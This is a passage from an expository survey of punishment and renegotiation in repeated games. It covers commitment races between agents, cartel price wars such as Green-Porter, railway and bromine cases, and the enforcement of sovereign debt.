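Repentance is at least as good as both alternatives against either opponent. An offender who has to repent gains nothing by cheating, so the offer to resume cooperation does not encourage cheating. An agent choosing a policy in advance can therefore include a way back to cooperation, provided that offenders end up no better off than if they had never cheated.

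DiGiovanni recognises a similar danger in bargaining, where agents who expect renegotiation to make conflict less harmful may demand more from the start, much as insured people may take greater risks. For example, an agent might demand 60 per cent of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part in renegotiation, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not.

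The agenda considers two safeguards. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence is stricter, and requires the agent to make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part. The agent in the example meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

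The agenda also points out a flaw in the 2025 procedure. The procedure offers the guaranteed payoff even to a counterpart that bargains more aggressively, so the counterpart risks little by bargaining that way. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but DiGiovanni wants to confirm it formally.

### Commitment races

An agent that always carries out its policy can also make threats that would not be credible from anyone else. It can use them to protect cooperation, but also to demand more than an equal share. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a player adopts the policy "demand": defect in every odd round, cooperate in every even round, and defect forever if the other player ever defects. The other player's best reply is to cooperate in every round. When δ is 0.9, this gives the other player an average payoff of 0.42 and the player who made the demand 2.53.

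Now suppose each player chooses between this policy and "yield", which means giving the best reply to a demand and cooperating with another player who yields. Their average payoffs are:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 2, 2 | 0.42, 2.53 |
| **Player 1 demands** | 2.53, 0.42 | 0, 0 |

Each player would like to commit to a demand before the other does, as long as the other finds out in time to yield. Researchers call this a commitment race. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. They could promise to withdraw their demands if these turned out to be incompatible. But each might fear that the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more, and so prefer to make its demand unconditional.

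Being updateless does not settle which policy to choose. In the table, demanding looks better in advance to a player who thinks the other will yield with probability above 4/9. If both players think so, both demand and get 0 in every round, even though each carried out the policy that looked best beforehand.

The researcher Martín Soto argues that updatelessness leaves the problem of coordination unsolved. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns about others can respond to them better, but others may exploit that dependence. The agent therefore has to decide in advance which information to use, and agents with different initial beliefs may decide differently. DiGiovanni cites Soto for a related concern, that agents afraid of exploitation may look only at coarse facts about each other, such as whether the other renegotiates at all. A player might then bargain harder against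 everyone who renegotiates, which would violate the assumption that renegotiation is not punished.

One reply is that sensible agents should not reward such commitments. A player who faces a demand could yield with a probability slightly below 79 per cent and otherwise defect in every round. The player making the demand would then average less than 2, the payoff when two players yield to each other. Resisting in this way lowers the resisting player's own average from 0.42 to about 0.33, but anyone who foresees it has no reason to make the demand.

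The reply works against agents who make demands because they expect others to give in, and who would change their policy if they learned otherwise. It doesn't stop an agent that has already committed based on different beliefs. It also doesn't help if the two agents disagree about what division is fair and each resists the other's proposal as an unfair demand. Soto's argument and this reply are therefore about the same game, but they differ in their assumptions about what the agents will believe when they commit.

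A safe Pareto improvement could make a clash less harmful without deciding whose demand was fair. In the table, two players whose demands clash might agree to fall back on 0.42 each, which is what a player gets by yielding to a demand. But if they expected this fallback when choosing their policies, demanding would do as well as yielding against a player who demands, and better against one who yields. Both would make demands and end up with 0.42, even if they would have yielded and received 2 each without the fallback. To prevent this, the players would have to choose their policies as if the fallback did not exist, as foreknowledge independence requires.

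## Price wars and punishment in cartels

Courts do not enforce price-fixing agreements, so cartel members must rely on threats. But they often cannot tell whether anyone has broken the agreement. If a firm sees only its own output and the market price, a low price may mean that a rival has secretly sold more or that customers have bought less. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. George Stigler argued in 1964 that when no new competitors can enter a market, secret price cutting is the greatest obstacle to collusion.

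### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel can survive in such a market. In their model, firms sell identical goods and choose only how much to produce. Demand varies at random, and the firms see the resulting price but not the level of demand or each other's output. They follow this plan:

1. Every firm holds its output down to an agreed level.
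2. If the price stays at or above an agreed trigger price, the firms do the same in the next round.
3. If the price falls below the trigger, every firm switches to its one-shot equilibrium output for a fixed number of rounds, whatever happens to the price in the meantime.
4. The firms then return to the agreed output until the price next falls below the trigger.

A firm that secretly produces more earns more in that round but makes a price war more likely. Let *a* be the probability that the price falls below the trigger when every firm complies, and let a war last *L* rounds. In terms of average payoffs, Green and Porter's formula is

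average payoff = one-shot profit + (collusive profit − one-shot profit) × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ + *a*(δ − δᴸ⁺¹)).

The last factor is the share of the gains from collusion that the firms keep despite the wars.

This made-up numerical example is based on the duopoly with an average price of 2 − X. A firm earns 1/2 per round from colluding, 9/16 from cheating and 4/9 during a war. Suppose δ is 0.99 and the price falls below the trigger with probability 0.05 if both firms comply and 0.25 if one of them cheats. Cheating once then gains a firm 0.0625 and makes a war 20 percentage points more likely.

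| Length of a war | Expected loss from cheating once | Share of the gains from collusion that the firms keep |
|---|---|---|
| 8 rounds | 0.061 | 72% |
| 9 rounds | 0.067 | 70% |
| 20 rounds | 0.105 | 53% |
| Permanent | 0.185 | 17% |

Price wars of nine rounds are just long enough to deter cheating. Longer wars deter it more strongly but waste more profit, because weak demand triggers wars even when both firms comply. With nine-round wars, the firms spend an average of 9 of every 29 rounds in a price war.

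No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows it, so when the price falls below the trigger, the firms can infer that demand was weak. They must still fight the price war, because a firm could overproduce without being punished if the others ignored low prices. As with Nash reversion, no firm gains by staying out of the war alone.

But the firms would gain by calling off the war together. In the example, each would save about 0.34, and there is no injured party to object. The equilibrium is therefore not weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP).

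In Green and Porter's model, price wars, in which prices fall suddenly and later recover sharply, keep a cartel together. This result changed how economists read price data. Many had taken such episodes as a sign that a cartel had collapsed and re-formed, and some had concluded that the authorities did not need to intervene in these markets. Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly prices, a 2.5 per cent chance per week of triggering a war, and wars of ten weeks, which would have about one war a year.

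### Weaker collusion in booms

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, assume that firms can see how strong demand is before they act. Cheating is most tempting in booms, because a firm that cheats then gains more than usual, while the punishment comes later, when demand will probably be back to normal.

Another made-up example uses the duopoly in which firms compete on price. A sole seller's profit is *p*(2 − *p*) in a normal round and twice that in a boom, and the two are equally likely. A firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole market for one round, after which both earn nothing. With full collusion, each firm would earn 0.5 in a normal round and 1 in a boom, and undercutting would double its profit for that round. When δ is 0.55, the future profits it would lose are worth about 0.92, which is enough to deter undercutting in a normal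 round but not in a boom.

The firms can solve this by charging less in booms. If they cut the boom price from 1 to about 0.54, each earns 0.79 in a boom, and the future profits at stake are also worth 0.79, so no firm gains by cheating. The price therefore falls by almost half when the number of customers doubles, although no firm is punishing another. The result depends on booms being short, because if strong demand today made strong demand tomorrow more likely, the firms would also have more to lose by cheating.

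An earlier version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), tests the idea on American cement prices from 1947 to 1981. When the economy grew one percentage point faster, real cement price growth was about 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. Rotemberg and Saloner acknowledge that changes in the industry's capacity or other factors might explain part of this pattern.

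### Choosing the punishment and the test

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti looked for the best punishments under imperfect monitoring, first for cartels in 1986 and then for a wider class of games in 1990. They attach a continuation payoff to every price the firms might observe. As in their method for computing penal codes, these payoffs must come from equilibria and leave no firm with a reason to deviate now.

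A punishment wastes least when the firms reserve it for prices that are much more likely after cheating than after compliance. Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that a milder punishment for a wider range of prices would distinguish less well between the two. The firms therefore react to few prices, but as harshly as they credibly can, by switching from their best symmetric equilibrium to their worst. After every round they start either the best or the worst equilibrium again, so they only ever produce two quantities.

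In the worst equilibrium, firms can produce more than in the one-shot equilibrium, as in a stick-and-carrot punishment, and the price war lasts for a random length of time. A high price during the war suggests that a firm is producing less than the punishment requires, so the war continues until the price falls low enough.

Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, treat the detection of cheating as a statistical test. In their model, the players agree to randomize with certain probabilities but see only the resulting actions. Each player keeps testing whether the others' past actions fit the agreed probabilities, and switches permanently to punishment once there is enough evidence that they do not. A player using such a test may punish someone innocent or fail to detect a cheat.

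Capitaine and colleagues propose two tests for cheating. One evaluates the whole record after every round, keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player below a limit chosen in advance, and detects a cheat within a finite expected time. But it covers only players who deviate in the same way every round, and it yields only a Nash equilibrium, so the threat of punishment need not be credible.

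The other test divides the game into batches of rounds and checks each batch separately. It deters deviations of any kind and gives a subgame perfect equilibrium, under a definition that lets players ignore very improbable histories. But it does not limit the overall risk of punishing an innocent player. For instance, if each batch had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, cooperation would have a 50 per cent chance of ending by mistake within 69 batches.

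### A railway cartel in the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in demand alone could explain movements in its prices and shipments. He rejected this hypothesis in favour of one where the railways switched between collusion and competition. Lee and Porter (1984), in *Switching Regression Models with Imperfect Sample Separation Information*, reached the same conclusion with a method that allows for errors in the record of when the railways were competing.

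These results show that price wars happened but not what caused them. Rotemberg and Saloner's 1984 version sets Porter's estimates beside yearly figures on demand:

| Year | Porter's index of non-adherence to the cartel | Wheat shipped by rail (million bushels) | Days lakes closed to shipping, April to December | National grain harvest (1880 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 35 | 100 |
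| 1881 | 0.44 | 7.68 | 69 | 76 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 2.39 | 35 | 100 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 58 | 97 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 5.90 | 58 | 110 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 5.12 | 61 | 111 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 50 | 105 |

The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railways carried the most wheat. Rotemberg and Saloner take this as evidence that collusion fails when demand is high. Shipments might instead have been high because the wars made rail transport cheap, so they also look at lake ice and harvests, which both affect demand. Ice on the Great Lakes stopped ships from competing with the railways for the longest time in 1881 and 1885. A poor harvest could explain why there was no price war in 1883, although the lakes were closed for as long as in 1884. But the harvest was smallest of all in 1881, when there was a price war.

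Later evidence somewhat favours Green and Porter's theory. Ellison (1994) compared the two theories using the same cartel and found some support for Green and Porter's. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, added data on grain markets and rival forms of transport. They found that unexpected shocks in commodity markets, not demand cycles, triggered the cartel's unstable periods.

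Berry and Briggs tested whether the chance of a war depended only on the previous period or also on earlier ones. If wars have a fixed length, a war that has lasted nine weeks is more likely to end than one that has lasted two. They concluded that the railways' behaviour was closer to the pattern described by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, in which only the previous period matters.

### Six price wars in bromine

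Price data alone can rarely distinguish a punishment from a quarrel. The chemical company Dow's archives offer a better view of the bromine industry, where American and German producers colluded for most of the time from 1885 to 1914. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, used contracts, letters and internal memoranda to work out why each of its six price wars began:

| Price war | Length in weeks | Total fall in price | Main cause |
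|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–1887 | 22 | 6% | Bargaining |
| 1888 | 12 | 4% | Monitoring |
| 1891–1892 | 82 | 39% | Bargaining |
| 1902 | 6 | 43% | Monitoring |
| 1903 | 21 | 0% | Bargaining |
| 1905–1908 | 201 | 57% | Bargaining |

The war of 1888 began when German producers suspected, rightly or wrongly, that American firms were exporting to Europe. The war of 1902 began when Dow signed up new distributors and the old ones took this as a sign that it would undercut them. In both cases, an exchange of messages soon ended the war. These two wars account for only 18 of the 344 weeks of price war.

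The longest war was about territory. Dow had begun to sell in Europe, and in 1905 the Germans retaliated by offering bromides in New York at half the market price. Dow stockpiled its powder and sold more in Europe, where prices were higher. During the talks, Dow learned that the Germans expected a firm's sales during a price war to determine its share under the next truce, which gave both sides a reason to keep cutting prices. Under the eventual agreement, Dow left the European market in return for up to $32,000 a year.

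Levenstein (1997), in *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, concludes that the bromine wars were generally milder than Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's theory suggests, and that firms fought the more severe ones to force a renegotiation. The war of 1902 is a partial exception. It was very short and cut the price by 43 per cent, but the price stayed above Levenstein's estimate of the one-shot level.

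Threats of a price war mattered even when no war followed. In 1896 Dow's predecessor had the capacity to make over 350,000 pounds a year, but it later accepted a five-year limit of 200,000. It believed the cartel's distributors held 800,000 pounds in storage and would dump them on the market if it refused. Its treasurer predicted that the company would emerge from such a fight "with feathers gone, minus a leg". The managers asked for proof of the stocks.

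### The Sugar Institute

Fourteen firms with nearly all the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States founded the Sugar Institute in December 1927. Louis Placé, the vice president of one refinery, took more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. The refiners agreed to announce their prices openly and banned almost anything that could hide a discount, including quantity discounts, long-term contracts and unusual credit terms, but they did not directly fix prices or market shares. Their margins rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds of sugar.

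Some refiners cheated anyway. Spreckels, for example, gave a secret discount to a chain store in Detroit and overpaid truckers, who then worked a few hours for free for favoured customers. Other refiners rarely responded with a price war. Usually they identified the refiner at fault, it stopped, and the matter ended. If a violation was open or continued, they matched it. When one refiner charged the cheaper barge rate for rail shipments, others cut their rail rates to the same level. Retaliation, or the threat of it, extended to the whole agreement only in the South, where cheating was widespread.

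The weekly meetings allowed an accused firm to defend itself. In one case, investigators produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale to a broker, but Placé found that it merely reflected the seller's bookkeeping. Firms in Green and Porter's model accept unnecessary punishments so that nobody ever cheats, whereas the refiners' ability to investigate let them tolerate some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent. Placé's notes on nearly a hundred meetings record only a handful of occasions when anyone inferred cheating from sales figures or proposed adjusting market shares.

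Switching between collusion and price wars would also have been awkward for the refiners' brokers, who earned a commission on every sale. A refiner could not easily ask its brokers to obey the rules one week, ignore them the next and then obey them again.

### Making firms pay for selling too much

If a cartel can find out how much each member sold, it can make a member that sold too much pay the others. The citric acid cartel of the 1990s gave each firm a sales quota and had Swiss auditors check the reported figures. A firm that exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from firms that had fallen short. At a meeting in November 1991, the members decided that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. Production stayed very close to the cartel's plan. The lysine cartel, whose members made an additive for animal feed, had a similar scheme.

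Suppose a firm earns 10 on each ton and sells 100 tons too many. If it has to buy 100 tons from a rival at the cartel price instead of producing them, it gives up about the 1,000 it gained, and the rival earns that amount. A firm that exceeded its quota by luck also has to pay, but the cartel loses little overall, whereas a price war would hurt every member. The firm that receives the payment has no reason to waive it, so the punishment survives renegotiation for the same reason as repentance in the prisoner's dilemma. The offender pays because refusing would put the agreement at risk.

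Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) analyse collusion when sales are public but prices are secret, the situation Stigler had in mind. In their model, punishments that treat all firms alike cannot sustain collusion, but payments from firms that sell more than their quotas to firms that sell less can.

The bromine producers' 1908 agreement provided for price wars as punishment, but the producers never used them. When they suspected cheating, they tried to identify the culprit, sometimes by chemically analysing bromides found on the wrong continent. The culprit then paid the other side through a bank account.

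Vitamin producers used purchases to deal with an outsider as well. In 1993, Roche agreed to buy 155 tonnes of vitamin B2 from Coors, half of Coors's capacity, to keep Coors from selling its surplus on the open market. BASF in turn would buy 43 tonnes from Roche to share the burden.

### Whether antitrust law can help a cartel

Barbara McCutcheon argued in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?* (1997) that antitrust law might make collusion easier. Firms that can meet freely will also meet after one of them cheats and agree to skip the punishment. If each meeting risks a fine, they may be willing to meet once to set up the cartel but not again to call off a price war, so the law can make their threats of punishment credible.

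The quantity-setting duopoly shows when this could work. At δ = 0.9, permanent collusion is worth a total of 0.56 more to each firm than permanent competition. Punishing cheating with two rounds at the one-shot output costs each firm about 0.11 in total, which is enough to deter cheating. If a meeting costs each firm 0.2 in expected fines, the firms will pay that to start the cartel but not to cancel the punishment. An expected fine of more than 0.56 would prevent the cartel from forming.

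The Sugar Institute's experience counts against the argument. Its members met every week, and Placé's notes record no suggestion that they meet less often and no case in which firms bargained their way out of a punishment. The refiners needed meetings to interpret their rules, close loopholes and settle accusations. McCutcheon acknowledged that her model left out incomplete agreements and imperfect monitoring. Cooper and Kühn's experiment, in which chat between rounds increased collusion, is also evidence against the argument.

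Antitrust enforcement might also help cartels form. Bos, Peeters and Pot (2013) show in *Do antitrust agencies facilitate meetings in smoke-filled rooms?* that firms that cannot sustain collusion without talking may form an explicit cartel when customers are slow to switch sellers, expected penalties are limited and the authorities are good enough at catching cartels.

### Punishment, bargaining or breakdown

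Levenstein's review of nineteenth-century cartels suggests how to tell different kinds of price war apart:

| | Punishment | Bargaining | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the war starts | Prices or sales fall, and firms cannot rule out cheating | A firm openly breaks the agreement | Firms secretly undercut each other |
| How it ends | The firms return to the old agreement | The firms agree on new terms | Often only through a merger |
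| Example | International Paper cut its price in 1905 and soon raised it again | Illinois Steel cut rail prices in 1896 to make its cartel change policy | Newsprint and wire nail makers in the 1890s |

Most of the serious price wars for which records survive were about bargaining or ended in breakdown. Green and Porter's mechanism seems to be real but accounts for a small part of the price wars, at least in bromine, where historians can read the firms' reasoning. However, the record of actual wars understates how much cartels depend on threats of punishment, because a threat that works well doesn't have to be carried out.

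*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of many cartels and found that they last about five years on average. Many collapse within a year, while others survive for a decade or longer. Cheating sometimes breaks them up, but new competitors and the need to adapt the agreement to changed conditions are bigger problems. Levenstein and Suslow's 2011 study of convicted international cartels found that cartels with compensation schemes were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to do so. Retaliation may be a symptom of trouble as well as a cause, so the second finding does not prove that punishing is a mistake.

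The railway cartel, which its own commissioner called a "house of cards", remains hard to classify. It spent about a quarter of its life in price wars, which is consistent with Green and Porter's theory. But one member, the Chicago and Grand Trunk, openly cut its rates because it wanted a larger share of the livestock traffic, and stopped when arbitrators agreed with it.

Debt may have made the railways too impatient for any threat of punishment to sustain their cartel for long. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) compares them with the express delivery companies of the same period, which also had a cartel but were creditors rather than debtors. The express cartel never broke down. With only two cartels, it is hard to separate the effect of debt from other differences between the industries.

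## Sovereign debt and the threat of exclusion from credit

A government that borrows abroad signs a legal contract, but its lenders have little power to enforce it. The country's own courts may refuse to hear their case, and foreign courts have traditionally been reluctant to judge another state. Lenders who win in court still have to find assets to seize. Many governments repay anyway. In *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) explain this mainly by the threat that a defaulting government will be unable to borrow again.

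### The threat of never borrowing again

Eaton and Gersovitz consider a country whose income rises and falls. It borrows in bad years and repays in good ones to keep its spending steadier. If it defaults, lenders exclude it from credit forever, and its spending has to follow its income.

A hypothetical country earns 120 in good years and 80 in bad years, which alternate. It borrows 18 in each bad year and repays 20 in the next good year, so lenders with a δ of 0.9 break even. The country also has a δ of 0.9, and its utility is the logarithm of its spending, so a 1 per cent change in spending matters equally to it at any level.

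If the country refuses to repay, it spends 120 instead of 100 this year, but only 80 instead of 98 next year. It repays if

ln(120/100) ≤ δ × ln(98/80).

The left side is 0.182 and the right side is 0.183, so the threat is just enough to prevent default. Later years repeat the same trade-off and don't change the answer. If lenders offered 19 at the same interest rate, the country would default, so they cap credit at about 18. A country with a steadier income has less to lose from exclusion. If income alternated between 110 and 90, for example, the threat could not support a loan of any size at this interest rate.

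A country with unpredictable income is most tempted to default after several bad years in a row. Lenders can charge more interest to cover this risk or postpone repayment until income recovers, but they can postpone safely only if they can tell bad luck from mismanagement.

### Defaulting and saving the money

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, a paper subtitled "Is to Forgive to Forget?", concluded that a reputation for repayment cannot support lending to small countries. Their argument allows lenders to exclude a defaulter from borrowing forever, but assumes that it can still save or buy insurance abroad:

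1. Lenders break even only if, at some point, the country's remaining repayments are worth more than the new loans it will receive.
2. At that point, the country defaults.
3. It pays some of the money it owed to a foreign bank or insurer, which promises to pay out whenever the old lenders would have lent.
4. These payouts cost the country less than its repayments would have, so it can spend more in some years and never has to spend less.
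5. Lenders foresee this and refuse to let the debt get that high. The same reasoning then rules out any smaller debt.

In the example, the country can deposit 16.2 abroad in each good year and withdraw 18 with interest in each bad year:

| What the country does | Spending in good years | Spending in bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither borrows nor saves | 120 | 80 |
| Borrows 18 and repays 20 | 100 | 98 |
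| Defaults, then deposits 16.2 abroad in good years | 103.8 | 98 |
| Defaults, then stores 18 in gold in good years | 102 | 98 |

Eaton and Gersovitz noted that creditors might confiscate a defaulter's foreign assets, leaving it only reserves that earn no interest, such as gold. Here, the country still does better by defaulting and holding gold than by repaying. A country with less predictable income would need larger reserves to get through a run of bad years, so access to credit would be worth more to it.

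Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lenders need direct sanctions, such as disrupting a debtor country's trade. Peruvian officials estimated that avoiding such sanctions after a total default would cost 10 to 15 per cent of the value of Peru's trade.

### Bargaining over the penalty

Permanent exclusion also has the same weakness as grim trigger. After a default, the country still wants to borrow in bad years and lenders could still profit from lending to it, so both gain if lending resumes.

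A companion model, Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, examines what renegotiation does to trade sanctions. A country in default needs its creditors' agreement to export without disruption. The two sides take turns proposing a payment, and they know that they may have to renegotiate any deal later. If they can make offers in quick succession, the country pays a share of the value of its exports equal to the smallest of

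β, (*P* − 1)/*P* and (*g* + *d*)/(2*g* + *d* + *r*).

Here β is the share of export revenue the country would lose if it traded without a deal, and *P* is the value abroad of goods worth 1 at home. The third expression measures bargaining strength, which depends on the rate *g* at which unsold goods spoil, the country's annual discount rate *d* and the interest rate *r* banks can earn elsewhere.

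Suppose β is 12 per cent, *P* is 1.5, *g* and *r* are 5 per cent, and *d* is 10 per cent. The three expressions are then 12, 33 and 60 per cent, so a country that exports 100 a year pays 12. At 5 per cent interest, its debt is worth 240, even if it nominally owes 400. Forgiving 100 of the 400 would change nothing, because the country would still owe more than its creditors could collect.

In this model, creditors never impose the penalty, but the threat of it determines how much the country pays. The threat is credible because creditors keep some of the goods they seize. Renegotiation does not remove the threat, because creditors can also disrupt next year's exports.

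The model assumes that creditors can and will disrupt trade. *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1998) cites historical research by Barry Eichengreen and Richard Portes that found lenders and their governments very reluctant to do so.

### Making the defaulter pay to return

Kletzer and Wright show that lending can survive without sanctions or courts. In their model, the borrower's income varies at random, and nobody can force either side to pay. If the borrower misses a payment, the lender stops lending until the borrower pays enough to give the lender all the gains from resuming. This leaves the borrower no better off than permanent exclusion would, even though lending can resume after as little as one round.

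In the example, a country that defaults in a good year gets no loan in the following bad year. It pays 20 in the next good year, and then lending resumes. The country gains 20 by defaulting, but losing a loan of 18 when it needs the money most is just enough to deter it.

The lender has no reason to agree to resume lending earlier. If it lent 18 in the bad year as usual, it would only break even when it got 20 back. By refusing, it gets the 20 without lending anything first. As with repentance in the prisoner's dilemma, the injured party gains from the punishment. Kletzer and Wright prove that no other subgame perfect equilibrium would be better for both sides at any stage, so their equilibrium meets all the definitions of renegotiation-proofness then in the literature.

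Another lender might still offer the defaulter 18 in the bad year. But when the 20 falls due, the first lender can offer to resume lending for a payment of 19. The country does better by accepting and not repaying the newcomer. The newcomer foresees this and doesn't lend. Kletzer and Wright call this "cheat the cheater" and note that Avner Greif documented similar punishments among medieval Maghribi traders.

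They give the same answer to the argument about saving abroad. A bank that accepts a defaulter's deposit could keep it, and in their equilibrium it does. Bulow and Rogoff's argument requires someone to enforce the bank's promise to repay the country, even though nobody enforces the country's promise to repay its lenders.

In practice, courts in financial centres do make banks honour a country's deposits, but they may also let creditors seize them. Kletzer and Wright's model assumes that goods cannot be stored, so a country cannot hoard gold. Their result therefore shows that lending can survive when a country could turn to rival lenders or foreign banks, but it does not extend to a country that can store enough wealth at home.

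The theory also requires the government to be patient. Kletzer and Wright consider a strongly risk-averse country whose output varies as much as was typical in Latin America in the 1980s. They calculate that loans can smooth its spending only if δ is above 0.92, and can smooth it fully only if δ is at least 0.96. If the country is slightly less risk-averse, these thresholds rise to 0.955 and 0.978. A government that expects to lose office soon may not be that patient.

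### What lenders lose and what defaulters pay

Historically, foreign lenders have usually charged enough to cover their losses from default. Kletzer and Wright cite Eichengreen and Portes's study of American foreign bonds from the 1920s. Nearly half of these bonds, by value, fell into default. Investors had typically expected 7 to 8 per cent, but loans to national governments returned 4.6 per cent, slightly more than the 4.1 per cent on US Treasury bonds.

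Peter Lindert and Peter Morton followed 1,552 bonds of ten governments, some already outstanding in 1850. The bonds promised returns about 2 percentage points higher than domestic government bonds but paid 0.42 points more. These averages suggest that lenders treated some defaults as a normal cost of business.

A restructuring usually replaces the old debt with new debt on easier terms. The creditors' loss, called a haircut, is

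haircut = 1 − present value of the new debt / present value of the old debt.

In *Sovereign Defaults*, Cruces and Trebesch (2011) estimated haircuts for 180 restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. The average was 37 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for American companies, whose creditors can go to a bankruptcy court. Half of the sovereign haircuts were below 23 per cent or above 53 per cent.

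Earlier studies had mostly recorded only whether a country defaulted, and found that lenders soon forgot. Cruces and Trebesch found larger and longer effects when they took the size of the haircut into account. They counted the years from a country's final restructuring until its government borrowed again from foreign banks or bondholders:

| | Haircut below 30% | Haircut above 30% |
|---|---|---|
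| Average time until the government borrowed again | 2.3 years | 6.1 years |

Across all cases, exclusion lasted 5.1 years on average, with a median of 3. Countries that imposed haircuts of more than 60 per cent were more likely than not to still be excluded after ten years.

Larger haircuts were also followed by higher borrowing costs. After allowing for differences between countries and years, Cruces and Trebesch find that a 40 per cent haircut is associated with interest rates about 2.7 percentage points higher in the first year after the restructuring and 1.3 points higher in the fourth and fifth years.

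These findings fit a theory in which lenders punish larger losses more severely, but they do not prove it, because a country in deep trouble is likely both to impose a large haircut and to remain a poor risk afterwards. The link between haircuts and exclusion holds after controlling for debt, growth and credit ratings, and when the poorest heavily indebted countries are left out. Cruces and Trebesch nevertheless say they cannot tell whether lenders are punishing the country, responding to its reputation or doing neither.

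### Why settlements take so long

Exclusion lasts longer than these figures suggest, because they measure time from the settlement rather than the default. In *Recovery Before Redemption*, Benjamin and Wright (2013) found that 112 defaults by 86 countries took an average of 8.5 years to settle, with a median of 7.3. Creditors lost about half of what they were owed, and longer defaults tended to end in larger losses (correlation 0.62).

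Such delays are hard to reconcile with the models of renegotiation. In Bulow and Rogoff's model the parties agree immediately, and in Kletzer and Wright's the punishment can end after one round. During the delay, both sides seem to give up years of profitable lending.

Benjamin and Wright argue that a country in default and its creditors may both prefer to delay a settlement. Since the country has little cash, it pays its creditors largely with new debt. If it is likely to default again, this new debt is worth little, and the country cannot raise its value by promising to repay. The two sides therefore wait until a change in the economy or in their bargaining power makes another default less likely. On average, output was 1.2 per cent below trend in the first year of a default and 0.4 per cent above it in the year of settlement.

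On this account, a country may stay out of the credit market for years even though no one intends to punish it. The expected delay can still deter default, and the two sides cannot renegotiate it away, because an earlier deal would not be better for both.

### Creditors who refuse to settle

The models also treat lenders as a single party or assume that they coordinate, whereas a country may owe money to thousands of bondholders. If most of them accept a haircut, those who refuse (holdouts) can sue for the full amount.

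Argentina defaulted in 2001, and in 2005 it exchanged most of the debt for new bonds at a haircut of more than half. Some creditors who had refused the exchange sued in New York under a *pari passu* clause in their bonds, which promised them equal treatment with other creditors. *Strategic Behavior in Sovereign Debt Restructuring* explains that American courts upheld the use of such clauses to stop a country from paying its new debts while older ones remain in default. Blocking these payments also limits the country's ability to borrow, since new lenders cannot count on being paid.

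The court could not make Argentina pay the holdouts, but it could block payments on the restructured bonds unless Argentina paid the holdouts too. Argentina refused, and in 2014 it defaulted on those bonds. It settled with the main holdouts in 2016 and sold new bonds abroad the same year.

Lawsuits like this make exclusion more credible, because the government and most of its creditors can no longer end it by themselves. They also make settlements harder to reach, because a creditor who accepts a haircut early may see holdouts get more later, and may even lose the payments due under the settlement.

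Creditors also have disputes outside court. Hagan and Setser (2024), in *Restructuring Sovereign Debt*, blame recent delays partly on the order of negotiations. Creditor governments generally have to commit to debt relief before private lenders do, and each group worries that the other will give up less.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows how much relief a country will need. Buchheit and Makoff (2024), in *A Better Value Recovery Mechanism for Sovereign Debt Restructurings*, point out that if forecasts are too optimistic, the country may have to restructure again, and if they are too pessimistic, creditors give up more than necessary. Payments that rise when the economy does better than expected can reduce creditors' unnecessary losses. They also resemble the arrangement in Kletzer and Wright's model, in which repayments depend on the borrower's income.

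### Punishment undone or priced in

In most cases, a defaulting country and its lenders eventually agree on a settlement, and the country is not excluded from credit forever. Countries that impose larger losses on lenders wait longer to borrow again and then pay more to do so. Renegotiation therefore appears to leave some punishment in place, whereas the objection to grim trigger implies that the parties would cancel it.

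In Kletzer and Wright's model, the defaulter compensates the lender it cheated. In practice, though, the old creditors bear the haircut, and the higher interest after a restructuring goes to whoever lends next. Higher interest is also a weak deterrent by itself because, as Eaton and Gersovitz observe, a country that intends to default again will not pay it.

The interest that the old creditors charged before the default may already have compensated them for their losses. If both sides expected the country to pay less in bad times, a moderate haircut is closer to an insurance payout than to an offence. This would explain why lenders readmit such countries fairly quickly but take longer to readmit those that impose very large losses. But lenders who cared only about the risk of another default would behave the same way, and the available data cannot separate the two explanations.

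## Punishment and renegotiation in laboratory experiments

Researchers can rarely tell from records of defaults and price wars why anyone punished, or what would have happened without the threat. In a laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs and the discount factor, record every choice, and decide whether subjects can talk to each other. Most subjects are university students, who earn money according to how they do in the game.

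### Games that end at random

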